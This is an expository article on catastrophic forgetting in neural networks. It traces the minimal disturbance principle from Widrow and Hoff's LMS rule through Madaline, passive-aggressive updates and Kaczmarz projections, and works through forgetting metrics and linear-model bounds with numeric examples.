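# Minimal-change updates as a defence against catastrophic forgetting

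## Learning in sequence and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt and large loss of earlier learned behaviour when a neural network trains on something new. It makes trained networks expensive to update. Training on the new data alone does not work, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend instead to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals. A cheaper defence, and one of the oldest, is to correct each new error while changing the network as little as possible. Whether this works depends on how one measures the size of the change and the amount of forgetting.

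### Weights, errors and gradient steps

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A small network has thousands of weights and a large language model has billions. Everything the network has learned is stored in their values.

Training sets those values. Each training example pairs an input with the right output, and the error measures how far the network's output is from the right one. The gradient of the error gives the rate at which the error would rise as each weight increased. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and training repeats such steps thousands or millions of times. A task is a set of examples that belong together, such as those for telling the digit 0 from the digit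 1.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. It takes two numbers, multiplies the first by *a* and the second by *b*, and adds the results. A gradient step changes each weight by the product of the error, that weight's input and a step size. We choose the step size so that one step removes the error. Both weights start at zero.

The first task is a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. One step takes the weights to *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which gives the correct output. The second task is also a single example, with input (1, 0) and correct output 3. The model outputs 1, so the error is 2. Since the second component of this input is zero, *b* stays the same and *a* rises to 3. The model now gets the second example right, but the first example's output also depends on *a* and has risen from 2 to 4.

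When learning one example changes the network's response to another, researchers call the change interference. It can happen even when the model is large enough to fit both examples. Here, the weights *a* = 3, *b* = −1 give the right output on both, and alternating between the two examples finds these weights. Each further round of corrections (first example, then second) halves the error on the first example, from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and so on towards zero. Mixed training works because training on each task repeatedly corrects the errors introduced by training on the other. When the tasks are learned one after the other, the second phase uses only the second task's error, so nothing moves the weights back towards values that suit the first.

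### The 1989 arithmetic experiment

People who built early networks knew that some forgetting would happen. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple sums.

They first trained a network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 additions that involve a two, while continuing to test it on the ones. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network did badly even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets, at the start of the second phase.

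A companion experiment copied a 1959 study in which people learned one list of word pairs and then a second list that gave the same cues new partners. People still remembered about half of the first list after an amount of practice on the second that left the network with almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the network's size and step size, freezing some weights and training longer on the first list, but none of this helped enough. When they mixed the two lists, the same network learned both without difficulty.

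The cause is the same as in the two-weight model, on a larger scale. A network of this kind spreads each sum over many weights, and the same weights carry the other sums too. A step that improves 4 + 2 therefore changes weights that 4 + 1 depends on. A designer cannot simply remove this sharing, because it lets the network respond sensibly to inputs it has never seen.

*Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2022) returns to the same addition problems and suggests that the collapse may come from a more basic mistake, which is having a network learn addition by pattern recognition when addition is an algorithm. This objection may hold for arithmetic, but it does not explain why networks also forget when they classify images, a task that does require pattern recognition.

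### Three kinds of test

Split MNIST, a standard image test, divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trains a network on one pair after another. Studies differ in what the network must do afterwards, and *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts the tests into three kinds. In a task-incremental test, the network is told which task an example comes from and only has to choose between the classes in that task (is this a 0 or a 1?). In a domain-incremental test, the question stays the same (is this digit even or odd?) while the inputs change, and the network is not told which task an example comes from. In a class-incremental test, the network must choose among all the classes it has been trained on so far, including classes that never appeared in the same task.

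They trained one network on each pair of digits in turn, for 2,000 steps per pair, and trained another of the same design on all the digits mixed together, for the same total of 10,000 steps.

| Kind of test | Accuracy after training in sequence | Accuracy after mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 19.9% | 98.2% |

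The class-incremental figure is about what a network would score if it recognised the last two digits perfectly and labelled every other digit as one of those two. The task-incremental figure is less impressive than it looks, because using a separate small network for each pair of digits, which rules out forgetting, scored 99.6%. A method that does well on task-incremental tests may therefore have solved very little of the problem.

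### The forgetting score

Accuracy at the end of training lumps together tasks that a network learned and lost with tasks it never learned. To separate them one needs a record of the error on every task after every stage of training. Write $e_{i,j}$ for the error on task $i$ after training on task $j$. After $T$ tasks the forgetting score is

$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(e_{i,T} - e_{i,i}\right),$$

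the average rise in error on the earlier tasks since the network learned each of them. Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, use this form with squared errors.

As an example, we add a third task to the earlier two-weight model, where the input (1, −1) should give the output 4. One step on this task moves the weights from (3, 1) to (4, 0). The squared errors after this step are as follows.

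| | After task 1: weights (1, 1) | After task 2: weights (3, 1) | After task 3: weights (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are the errors on each task just after training on it, and all are zero. By the end, the error has risen by 4 on task 1 and by 1 on task 2, so the forgetting score, the average of these increases, is 2.5. The weights (3, −1) would have given zero error on all three tasks.

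When forgetting is measured by accuracy instead of error, the score is the average fall in accuracy. Many papers reverse its sign and call it backward transfer. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) measure the fall from the best accuracy the network ever had on a task. If accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, their version gives 0.3 and the usual one gives 0.2. Theorists still start from the average rise in error. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) splits it into the rise on the old training examples and two terms for the gap between those examples and unseen ones.

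If the two-weight model had stopped learning after the first task, its weights would have stayed at (1, 1) and its errors at 0, 4 and 16 in every column. Because no error rises, its forgetting score would have been zero, even though it never learned the other two tasks. Its average error at the end would have been 6.7, compared with 1.7 for the model that kept learning. The average error at the end equals the average of the diagonal (what the network failed to learn) plus $(T-1)/T$ times the forgetting score (what it learned and then lost). Any method that restrains change can therefore lower its forgetting score by learning new tasks less well.

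Stability is the ability to keep old behaviour, and plasticity is the ability to learn new behaviour. A forgetting score measures only stability, so it needs to be reported with a measure of new-task performance. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses learning accuracy, the average accuracy on each task just after training on it. Chaudhry and colleagues use intransigence, which subtracts the network's accuracy on the new task from that of a reference network trained on all the data so far. Overall average accuracy can't replace these measures, because a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Even so, *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) finds that evaluations often treat plasticity as an afterthought.

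The tension between retaining old abilities and learning new ones persists in large models. For *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven language models of up to 80 billion weights on legal and medical material. Regularisation across the whole model, which limits how far training changes it, reduced forgetting but also reduced the gains from the new training.

### What a score can miss

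A forgetting score depends on which old abilities are tested. In the same study, a model from the Qwen family scored slightly higher on factual accuracy and instruction-following after legal training, but its scores on a test of multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%, a drop that a benchmark of facts alone would have missed.

Averaging also hides losses because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. They correct this count for chance, because two models guessing at random on two-choice questions would show such a change on a quarter of them even though no knowledge was lost. After this correction, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used training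 pipelines, less than the research literature had led them to expect. The collapse of 1989 is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical language model forgets in further training, even if the mechanism is the same.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a wrong answer was to being right. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares two classifiers that both get an old example wrong. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.48, just behind the top class at 0.49, and the second gives it 0.05, but measured by accuracy both have forgotten the example equally.

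A network with a bad forgetting score gives its users wrong answers on old tasks, but the score does not prove that training has wiped the old knowledge from the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg noticed in 1989 that a network which seemed to have lost everything could sometimes relearn it very fast. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting at different points in the same networks. Judged by their own output layers, networks trained in plain sequence had forgotten severely. A fresh output layer, trained on top of the frozen inner layers, recovered nearly all the old tasks. A third measure, of how well the inner layers still separated the old classes, fell in between. Retuning only the output layer of language models trained in plain sequence closed about three quarters of the gap to mixed training. For models that had used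 rehearsal (old examples mixed into the new training) or a penalty for departing from earlier outputs, it closed 96–99% of the gap.

### What "as little as possible" could mean

Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr named the minimal disturbance principle, which is to reduce the error on the current example while disturbing responses already learned as little as possible. The hope is that a network that changes no more than the new example requires will keep most of its old behaviour.

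The two-weight model shows why this needs more care than it seems to. After the first task its weights were (1, 1), and the shortest move that fixed the second task was to raise *a* by 2. That move doubled the output on the first task. A longer move, raising *a* by 2 and lowering *b* by 2, fixes the second task equally well and leaves the first output exactly where it was. The smallest change to the weights was not the smallest change to earlier behaviour, and it is behaviour that counts as forgotten or kept: *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting entirely by changes in a learner's predictions. Researchers have measured the size of a change in several ways:

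- by the straight-line distance between the old weights and the new ones;
- by its direction, so that a change is harmless if it avoids the directions that old examples use;
- by a distance that counts the movement of each weight according to how much old performance depends on it;
- by the size of the training steps, or by how many weights, or independent combinations of weights, training may alter;
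- by the change in the model's outputs, often as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

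## The smallest weight change that corrects one example

Straight-line distance is the oldest of these measures. Its use goes back to Adaline (for "adaptive linear"), a machine that Bernard Widrow and his doctoral student Ted Hoff built at Stanford to sort simple patterns into categories. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each of which sent +1 or −1 into the machine. Adaline multiplied these sixteen signals, and a seventeenth that was always +1, each by its own adjustable weight and showed the sum on a meter.

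The training procedure in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) needed no thought from the operator. For each pattern, the operator read the error off the meter and turned all seventeen gains by the same amount, each in whichever direction reduced the error. Each turn removed a seventeenth of the error, so it was zero after the last turn, and the operator could move on to the next pattern. Widrow and Hoff noted that if the operator returned to the first pattern after training on the second, its error would be small "but not necessarily zero". They were describing interference 29 years before McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic experiment.

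In one test they trained the machine on six patterns, versions of the letters T, G and F, in random order. After every correction they summed the squared errors on all six, which tracked the old responses as well as the newest one. Each pattern came back every few corrections, so the training was mixed rather than sequential.

### The principle and its history

Thirty years later, in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, Widrow and Lehr (1990) called the idea behind the procedure the minimal disturbance principle. They argued that unless a training rule follows this principle, it is hard to store all the required responses at the same time. They said the principle led to the discovery of the LMS (least mean square) rule, which generalises what Adaline's operator did by hand, and of several later rules for networks with more than one unit.

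By their account, the rule served for several months purely as a way of reducing errors before anyone noticed that it followed the gradient of the squared error, and so tended to lower the mean squared error over the whole training set. It got the name "LMS" only after that. The dates are consistent with this account. The Computer History Museum's *Widrow, Bernard oral history* puts the invention in the autumn of 1959, and Widrow and Hoff's report of June 1960 already contains the gradient derivation. But their account of the motive is a recollection from three decades later, and the 1960 report justifies the procedure as a search for the lowest mean squared error.

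### Deriving the rule

Turning all the gains equally corrects the error with the smallest change to the weights. Since every input is +1 or −1, the seventeen turns only have to add up to the error *e*. Turning a single gain by *e* would also correct the error, but it would move the weights a distance *e*. Turning all seventeen by *e*/17 moves them *e*/√17, about a quarter as far.

The general case needs a little notation. Write $w$ for the list of weights and $x$ for the new input. The output is $w\cdot x$, which means multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results. If the right answer is $y$, the error is $e = y - w\cdot x$. Changing the weights by $\Delta$ raises the output by $\Delta\cdot x$, so a change that removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the error has to satisfy $\Delta\cdot x=\alpha e$. The smallest such change solves

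$$\min_{\Delta}\ |\Delta|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\cdot x=\alpha e .$$

Peng and Vidal interpret this form of the LMS rule as an instance of the minimal disturbance principle. They treat the closeness of the new weights to the old ones as a proxy for how much past knowledge is kept.

To solve it, split $\Delta$ into a part along the input, $c\,x$, and a part $r$ at right angles to it. The second part does nothing for the error, because $r\cdot x=0$, but it adds $|r|^2$ to the squared length. The shortest change therefore has $r=0$. The constraint then becomes $c\,|x|^2=\alpha e$, which gives

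$$\Delta=\frac{\alpha e}{|x|^2}\,x .$$

This is the normalised form of the LMS rule. The change has length $\alpha|e|/|x|$ and points along the gradient of the squared error, which is why a rule for minimal change turned out to be gradient descent. With $\alpha=1$ it removes the whole error. Widrow and Lehr give 0.1 to 1 as the practical range for $\alpha$. Above 1 the rule overcorrects, and at 2 or more it is unstable. Dividing by $|x|^2$ makes the rule remove the same fraction of the error for inputs of any size, whereas a fixed step size without the division removes more of the error on large inputs than on small ones.

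### What the correction does to an old answer

No old example appears anywhere in that problem. The effect on one follows from the solution, because the response to an old input $x_{\text{old}}$ changes by $\Delta\cdot x_{\text{old}}$:

$$\text{change in old response}=\alpha\, e\,\frac{x_{\text{old}}\cdot x}{|x|^2}.$$

The interference grows with the size of the correction and with the overlap between the two inputs. It is zero when the inputs are at right angles, and when they are identical, the old response changes by as much as the new one.

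On Adaline, the overlap between two patterns is the number of inputs on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. Two patterns that agree on 13 of the 17 inputs have an overlap of 9, so eliminating the error on one shifts the response to the other by 9/17 of that error, or 53%. For patterns that agree on 9 of the 17, the shift is only 6%. Widrow and Hoff's description of the leftover error as "small" was therefore fair for dissimilar patterns.

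The smallest weight change that corrects a new example can still make the output for an old one wrong, as a case with two weights shows. The weights start at (1, 0) and give the correct output, 1, for the old input (1, 0). The new input (0.6, 0.8) should give 0 but gives 0.6, so the error is −0.6. This input has length 1, and with $\alpha=1$ the rule changes the weights by −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.36, −0.48). The change has length 0.6, the shortest that corrects the error. The new weights, (0.64, −0.48), give 0 for the new input, but the output for the old input drops from 1 to 0.64.

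The change (0, −0.75) also corrects the new example, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. It is a quarter longer than the smallest change, but it keeps the old answer at exactly 1, because that answer depends only on the first weight, which stays the same. The smallest change reduces the old answer by 36%. Finding the longer change requires some record of the old inputs' directions, which the LMS rule doesn't keep.

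### Is the disturbance minimal on average?

Widrow and Lehr did not promise that every old answer would survive. They argued that because the weight change is as small as possible, the rule disturbs responses to earlier patterns minimally "on the average". They offered no proof, but the claim is easy to test. Take $N$ old inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and average the squared disturbance over them:

$$D(\Delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\Delta\cdot x_i)^2 .$$

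Squaring stops a rise in one response from cancelling a fall in another. Suppose first that the old inputs all have length 1 and are spread evenly in all directions, meaning that their average squared component is the same along every direction. With $n$ weights that average must be $1/n$, so $D(\Delta)=|\Delta|^2/n$. The disturbance then depends only on the length of the change, so the shortest change disturbs the old responses least and the claim holds exactly.

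It stops being right once the old inputs favour some directions. The two-weight example could have ten old inputs, each either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

| Change to the weights | Length | Average squared disturbance, five old inputs of each kind | Average squared disturbance, nine (1, 0) and one (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.36, −0.48), the LMS rule | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.140 |
| (0, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.056 |

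When the old inputs are split evenly, the shorter LMS change does less damage than the longer one, but when nine of the ten lie along the first axis, it does two and a half times as much. The shortest change does the least damage for every possible new input only when the old inputs are even in the sense above.

Real inputs are rarely spread evenly, and one cause is how the designer encodes them. Two random patterns of zeros and ones share ones at about a quarter of their positions, so correcting the response to one moves the response to the other by about half the error. If −1 replaces 0, the agreements and disagreements roughly cancel, and the typical overlap is near zero. Widrow and Lehr recommended ±1 inputs, but because they make training converge faster.

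The other cause is that inputs for a real task resemble one another, so a large number of weights gives less protection than one might expect. If old inputs spread evenly over a million directions, fixing one new error typically shifts an old response by a thousandth of that error. If they spread over only ten directions, and the new input lies among the same ten, the typical shift is about a third of the error. Hinton and colleagues' hope in 1986 that small weight changes would mostly cancel out assumes inputs spread over many directions. McCloskey and Cohen's additions are closer to the ten-direction case, because problems such as 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 share half their input.

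A better defence of the LMS rule than the one about averages is that it limits the worst possible disturbance to old responses. If the old inputs are known only to have length 1, the worst case is an input that points along $\Delta$, whose response moves by $|\Delta|$. The shortest change minimises this movement, so it is a sensible choice when nothing else is known about the old inputs. But a network's designer usually knows something about what the network learned before, and can often do better.

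### Threshold units

Many early networks gave yes-or-no answers. A threshold unit computes a weighted sum as before, but outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The learning rule can therefore limit changes in a second way, by leaving the weights alone when the output is already correct. The LMS rule, by contrast, keeps adjusting the weights until the sum equals the target, even if the sign is already correct.

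Frank Rosenblatt developed his perceptron rule independently of the LMS rule and published it in the same year. It leaves the weights unchanged after a right answer. After a wrong one, it adds the input to the weights or subtracts it, depending on the direction of the error. Widrow and Lehr count this among the rules that follow the principle, and it does change the weights in the same direction as the LMS rule, but the size of the change isn't minimal. With ten active inputs of 1, a correction moves a sum that should be positive from −1 to +9. Widrow and Lehr also note that when no single unit can separate the patterns, the perceptron's weights tend to shrink towards zero, where even a small correction can dramatically alter what the unit does.

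Stanford's next machines combined many Adalines into a "Madaline". In the simplest, a first layer of Adalines all received the same input, and a fixed majority vote gave the output. William Ridgway worked out an adaptation procedure for such networks in his 1962 thesis, and versions of it are now called Madaline Rule I. The rule changes weights only when the vote is wrong. It then flips the outputs of just enough Adalines to reverse the majority, choosing those whose weighted sums are nearest zero.

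Suppose five units have sums of 0.8, 0.2, −0.1, −0.9 and −1.4, and the vote should be +1. Three units vote −1, so one has to switch, and the rule picks the unit at −0.1. The smallest weight change that brings a sum $s$ to zero has length $|s|/|x|$. All five units receive the same input $x$, so the unit whose sum is closest to zero needs the smallest change. The other four keep their weights, so their responses to earlier patterns stay the same.

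*Madaline Rule II*, by Winter and Widrow, extends this to networks with several adjustable layers. A change in the first layer now reaches the output through other trained units, so its effect is harder to predict, and the rule has to test each change. When the network makes an error, the rule flips the first-layer unit whose sum is nearest zero and counts the wrong outputs. If there are fewer than before, it keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries the next unit. If no single flip is enough, it tries pairs, then triples. It skips units far from their thresholds, because the more a unit's weights move, the more likely the unit is to respond differently to other patterns. The rule adjusts the output units only if errors remain after these trials.

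Winter and Widrow acknowledge that these small changes often had large effects. A series of first-layer flips could radically change the signals reaching the second layer, making the network wrong on many patterns it had previously answered correctly. They relied on further training to correct these errors when the patterns were presented again. Sometimes two groups of patterns caused the same units to switch back and forth indefinitely, so they adjusted the rule to favour units it had changed less often. Training also sometimes got stuck because no small first-layer change would help. In that case, they wrote, the minimal disturbance principle "must be abandoned" in favour of a change that might be drastic.

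Their experiments measured how well one network learned to imitate a second, fixed network that supplied the right answers. The trained network rarely got its whole training set right, although it sometimes came close, and its accuracy swung widely from moment to moment. The patterns came in random order and kept returning, so these experiments don't measure catastrophic forgetting.

### Does backpropagation follow the principle?

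Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient in a network with several layers. It works backwards from the output error to find how much each unit contributed, then changes each unit's weights along that unit's own input. Widrow and Lehr include it among the rules that rely on minimal disturbance. They base this on a third Madaline rule, which finds gradients by slightly changing each unit's sum and measuring the effect on the output error. When these changes are small, the rule makes the same updates as backpropagation. Each unit's weights change in the LMS direction, and the changes are largest for the units that can reduce the error most.

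As a statement about weights, this is correct for very small steps. The error falls fastest along the negative gradient, so among all tiny weight changes that lower the error by a given amount, the one in that direction is the shortest. The derivation is the same as for the LMS rule. However, ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size instead of choosing the step to remove a set fraction of the error, so it may remove very little of the error or overshoot.

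The claim is much weaker for responses. The interference formula carries over to small steps in a layered network if we replace each input with the list of rates at which the network's output on that input would change with each weight. Two inputs that look quite different can have similar lists, because they pass through many of the same later weights. The lists also change during training, so two examples that hardly interfere at the start may interfere badly later.

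McCloskey and Cohen had trained their arithmetic network with backpropagation the year before, and it forgot catastrophically. If backpropagation obeys the minimal disturbance principle, then following that principle does not prevent catastrophic forgetting.

Also in 1989, Heileman, Georgiopoulos and Brown proposed a *Minimal Disturbance Back-Propagation Algorithm* that aimed to reduce the squared error while changing the connection weights as little as possible. They reasoned that this would also disturb previously trained information as little as possible, but the two-weight example shows that the smallest weight change does not necessarily cause the least disturbance. In simulations their algorithm was more robust than standard backpropagation and converged much faster, but neither result is evidence that a network keeps old answers after learning new ones.

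### Passive-aggressive updates

The constrained problem behind the LMS rule came back in machine learning in the 2000s, this time with proofs. Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, considered a learner that sees one example at a time, guesses +1 or −1 and then finds out the right answer $y$. They asked for a right answer with some room to spare, meaning that $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which they call the margin, should be at least 1. The shortfall is the loss, $\ell=\max(0,\,1-y\,(w\cdot x))$, and the new weights are the closest ones to the old that bring it to zero:

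$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{\ell}{|x|^2}\,y\,x .$$

When the margin is already 1 or more, the learner is passive and leaves the weights unchanged. Otherwise it is aggressive and changes them just enough to raise the margin to 1. Crammer and colleagues justify staying close to the old weights on the usual grounds that it retains what the learner learned in earlier rounds.

The passive-aggressive formula was less new than its analysis. In his 1963 thesis, C. H. Mays, another member of the Stanford group, had proposed a rule that left a unit's weights unchanged if its answer was right and its weighted sum lay outside a "dead zone" around zero. Otherwise, it applied the LMS rule. With a dead zone from −1 to 1 and $\alpha=1$, his update is the same as the passive-aggressive one.

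Crammer and colleagues also allowed for the new example being wrong, which the principle does not cover. A learner that must fit every example will damage good weights to fit one bad label. Suppose an input has length 1 and the current weights put it on the correct side with a sum of 3, but its label is wrongly −1. The loss is 4, and the basic update moves the weights by 4. One of their gentler versions caps the move at a constant $C$, so with $C=0.5$ the weights move by only 0.5. The other divides the loss by $|x|^2+1/(2C)$ instead of $|x|^2$, which moves them by 2 with the same $C$. This second version is equivalent to choosing an $\alpha$ below 1. Both versions leave some error on the new example in order to stay closer to the old weights.

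Their guarantee for the basic algorithm is that if some fixed weights $u$ would give every example a margin of at least 1, and no input is longer than $R$, then the squared losses add up to at most $|u|^2R^2$, however long the sequence. But each loss in that sum is measured on a new example just before the learner adapts to it, while a forgetting score is measured on examples the learner has already seen.

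In the proof, every correction brings the weights closer to $u$, which is relevant to forgetting. The same thing happens in the two-weight example, where only the weights (1, −0.75) fit both inputs. The LMS correction reduced the distance to that point from 0.75 to 0.45, even though it made the old answer worse. So for a linear model that can fit every example, a worse old answer after one step doesn't mean that training has gone the wrong way. Whether that answer recovers depends on the corrections that follow.

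### The same rule as a memory inside sequence models

Some recent language models apply the rule while reading text as well as during training. A delta-rule layer keeps a small matrix $S$ as a working memory, in which each word or word fragment stores a value $v$ under a key $k$. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) sets out an update equivalent to $S+\beta\,(v-Sk)\,k^{\top}$. The layer looks up the memory's current value for the key, $Sk$, and writes in a fraction $\beta$ of the difference between $v$ and that value. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) credits this update to Widrow, and *Depth Memory* (2026) traces it to the Widrow–Hoff rule and describes it as one gradient step per token. When keys have length 1, as in the robot-control model of *DRAM* (2026), $\beta$ is exactly the $\alpha$ of the LMS rule, and the interference formula applies unchanged,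 so a write under one key disturbs the value under another in proportion to their overlap. Simpler layers of this kind add every new pair whatever the memory already holds, whereas the delta rule writes only the difference, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) points out. Storing a pair that the memory already holds correctly therefore leaves the memory unchanged.

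## What repeated small corrections retain in linear models

The smallest correction for a new example can make an old answer worse, but later corrections may repair the damage. For linear models, theorists have worked out when this happens and how fast.

### Corrections as projections

In a model with two weights, the pairs of weights that give the right answer on one example form a straight line. A full LMS correction ($\alpha=1$) projects the weights onto that line, moving them to its nearest point. Training on a sequence of examples therefore projects the weights onto each example's line in turn. With more weights, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

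The mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published this procedure in 1937, two decades before Adaline, as a way to solve systems of linear equations. It picks one equation at a time and moves to the solution of that equation closest to the current estimate (Dereziński and Dong, 2026, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*). If each training example is treated as an equation, $w\cdot x=y$, this is the LMS rule with $\alpha=1$.

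Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) showed in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that the same result holds when a task contains many examples, as most do. They used gradient descent to train a linear model on each task until its error was zero, with more weights than the task needed. Every gradient step moves the weights along the task's own inputs, so ordinary training makes the smallest total change that fits the task, without any added restraint.

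Suppose some weights $w^*$ fit every example in every task, and call $g=w-w^*$ the gap. Since $y=w^*\cdot x$, the error on an example is $e=-g\cdot x$. A correction on the example $x_t$ then changes the gap to

$$g_t=g_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{g_{t-1}\cdot x_t}{|x_t|^2}\,x_t .$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes the part of the gap that lies along the current input and leaves the rest alone. Taking squared lengths gives

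$$|g_t|^2=|g_{t-1}|^2-\alpha(2-\alpha)\,\frac{e_t^2}{|x_t|^2},$$

where $e_t$ is the error just before the correction. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 the gap never grows, and larger errors shrink it more.

The error on an old example can still grow, because it depends only on the part of the gap that lies along the old input. A correction shortens the gap but may also turn it towards that input. In the two-input example of the previous section, correcting the new example shortened the gap to the shared solution, (1, −0.75), from 0.75 to 0.45. But the gap had been at right angles to the old input, and afterwards 0.36 of it lay along that input, so the error on the old example rose from 0 to 0.36. For inputs of length 1, no error can exceed the length of the gap, so shortening the gap lowers the largest possible error on any old example.

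### Two tasks in alternation

If training continues by alternating between the two examples, the damage fades.

| Example corrected | Weights afterwards | Error on the other example | Distance to the shared solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Old | (1, −0.48) | 0.216 | 0.27 |
| New | (0.8704, −0.6528) | 0.1296 | 0.162 |

Each further correction multiplies both the error and the distance by 0.6, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs.

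For any two inputs of length 1, let $c$ be the square of that cosine. Peng and Vidal show that if training starts from zero weights and makes $T$ full corrections, with $T$ even, the mean squared error over the sequence is at most

$$c^{\,T-1}(1-c)\,|w^*|^2\;\le\;\frac{|w^*|^2}{e\,(T-1)},$$

where $e$ is now the constant 2.718. After ten corrections the limit is about 4% of $|w^*|^2$, whatever the two inputs are, provided they are not parallel and some weights fit both.

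The limit doesn't depend on $c$ because two effects offset each other. When the inputs are nearly parallel, $c$ is close to 1 and the gap closes very slowly, but a correction for one example is then nearly right for the other too, so both answers can be almost correct while the weights are still far from $w^*$. Evron and colleagues' 2022 analysis also covers tasks with many examples, and its exact worst case is about half the limit above.

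The left-hand side of the same formula is largest at $c=(T-1)/T$, so the inputs that interfere most are 45 degrees apart after one round of training and only 18 degrees apart after five. The most forgetting therefore comes from moderately similar tasks at first and from very similar tasks after many repetitions.

An oversized correction can lead to the shared solution faster than making the smallest correction every time. For two alternating tasks, Peng and Vidal give a schedule that reaches the solution exactly at the third correction by using $\alpha=1/(1-c)$ for the second. In the example, the first correction takes the weights from zero to (1, 0). Since $c=0.36$, the second has $\alpha=1.5625$ and takes the output on the new input from 0.6 past the correct 0 to −0.3375. The weights become (0.4375, −0.75), and the output on the old input falls from 1 to 0.4375, whereas the smallest correction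 would lower it only to 0.64.

Both answers are now wrong, but the second weight is correct. Correcting the old example changes only the first weight, so the third correction sets the weights to (1, −0.75).

This trick has little practical use. The trainer must know how much the two tasks overlap, which the LMS rule does not record, and the step becomes very large when the inputs are nearly parallel. Nobody has found the best step sizes for more than two recurring tasks. Still, the trick shows that a larger disturbance now can reduce forgetting two steps later.

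### When each task comes only once

Forgetting is mostly a concern when tasks do not come back. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that a linear model trained on two tasks, one after the other, forgets nothing, whatever the right answers are, if and only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. Principal angles describe how the directions used by one task's inputs lie relative to those used by the other's. The condition holds, for example, when one task uses only directions that the other also uses, or when the two tasks' directions are at right angles to each other.

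Longer sequences of small corrections can destroy almost everything learned earlier. Suppose a two-weight model should always output the second component of its input, so the weights (0, 1) fit every example. The model starts with zero weights and learns one example at a time, making the smallest weight change that fits it. The first input is (1, 0), and each later input is rotated by one more degree until the 91st is (0, 1). No correction moves the weights by more than 0.0175, but the final weights are (0.986, 1), and the output on the first input is 0.986 instead of 0.

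Each correction in this sequence turns the gap by one degree but shortens it by only 0.015%. After 90 corrections, the gap is nearly as long as at the start and lies exactly along the first input. This gradual change caused far more forgetting than an abrupt one would have. If the model had gone straight from the first input to the last, it would have forgotten nothing, because those two inputs are at right angles.

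The average squared error over these 91 examples is 0.49, about half the maximum of 1. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences that come much closer to the maximum by placing most tasks near the first one and making the last almost perpendicular to them. With $T$ tasks, each seen once, the error falls short of the maximum by at most order $1/\sqrt{T}$. So making the smallest weight change on every task does not guarantee that a model avoids near-total forgetting.

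### Random and cyclic orders

The guarantees hold again if the examples arrive in random order. Suppose each example is drawn independently from one distribution, the inputs have length 1, and some weights $w^*$ fit every example. Let $\lambda$ be the average squared component of the inputs along the direction where that average is smallest. Averaging the formula for the squared gap over the draw shows that each correction multiplies the expected squared gap by at most $1-\alpha(2-\alpha)\lambda$. The same shrinking upper bound applies to the expected squared error. With inputs spread evenly over 100 directions and $\alpha=1$, the factor is 0.99, and about 69 corrections halve the expected squared gap.

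If the inputs have little component along some direction, $\lambda$ is close to zero and this guarantee is nearly useless. Summing the formula for the squared gap over $T$ full corrections gives a better one. If the weights start at zero, the squared errors just before each correction sum to at most $|w^*|^2$. When tasks are drawn at random, each of these squared errors is an unbiased estimate of the model's average squared error over all tasks at that step. The expected squared error before a randomly chosen one of the $T$ corrections is therefore at most $|w^*|^2/T$.

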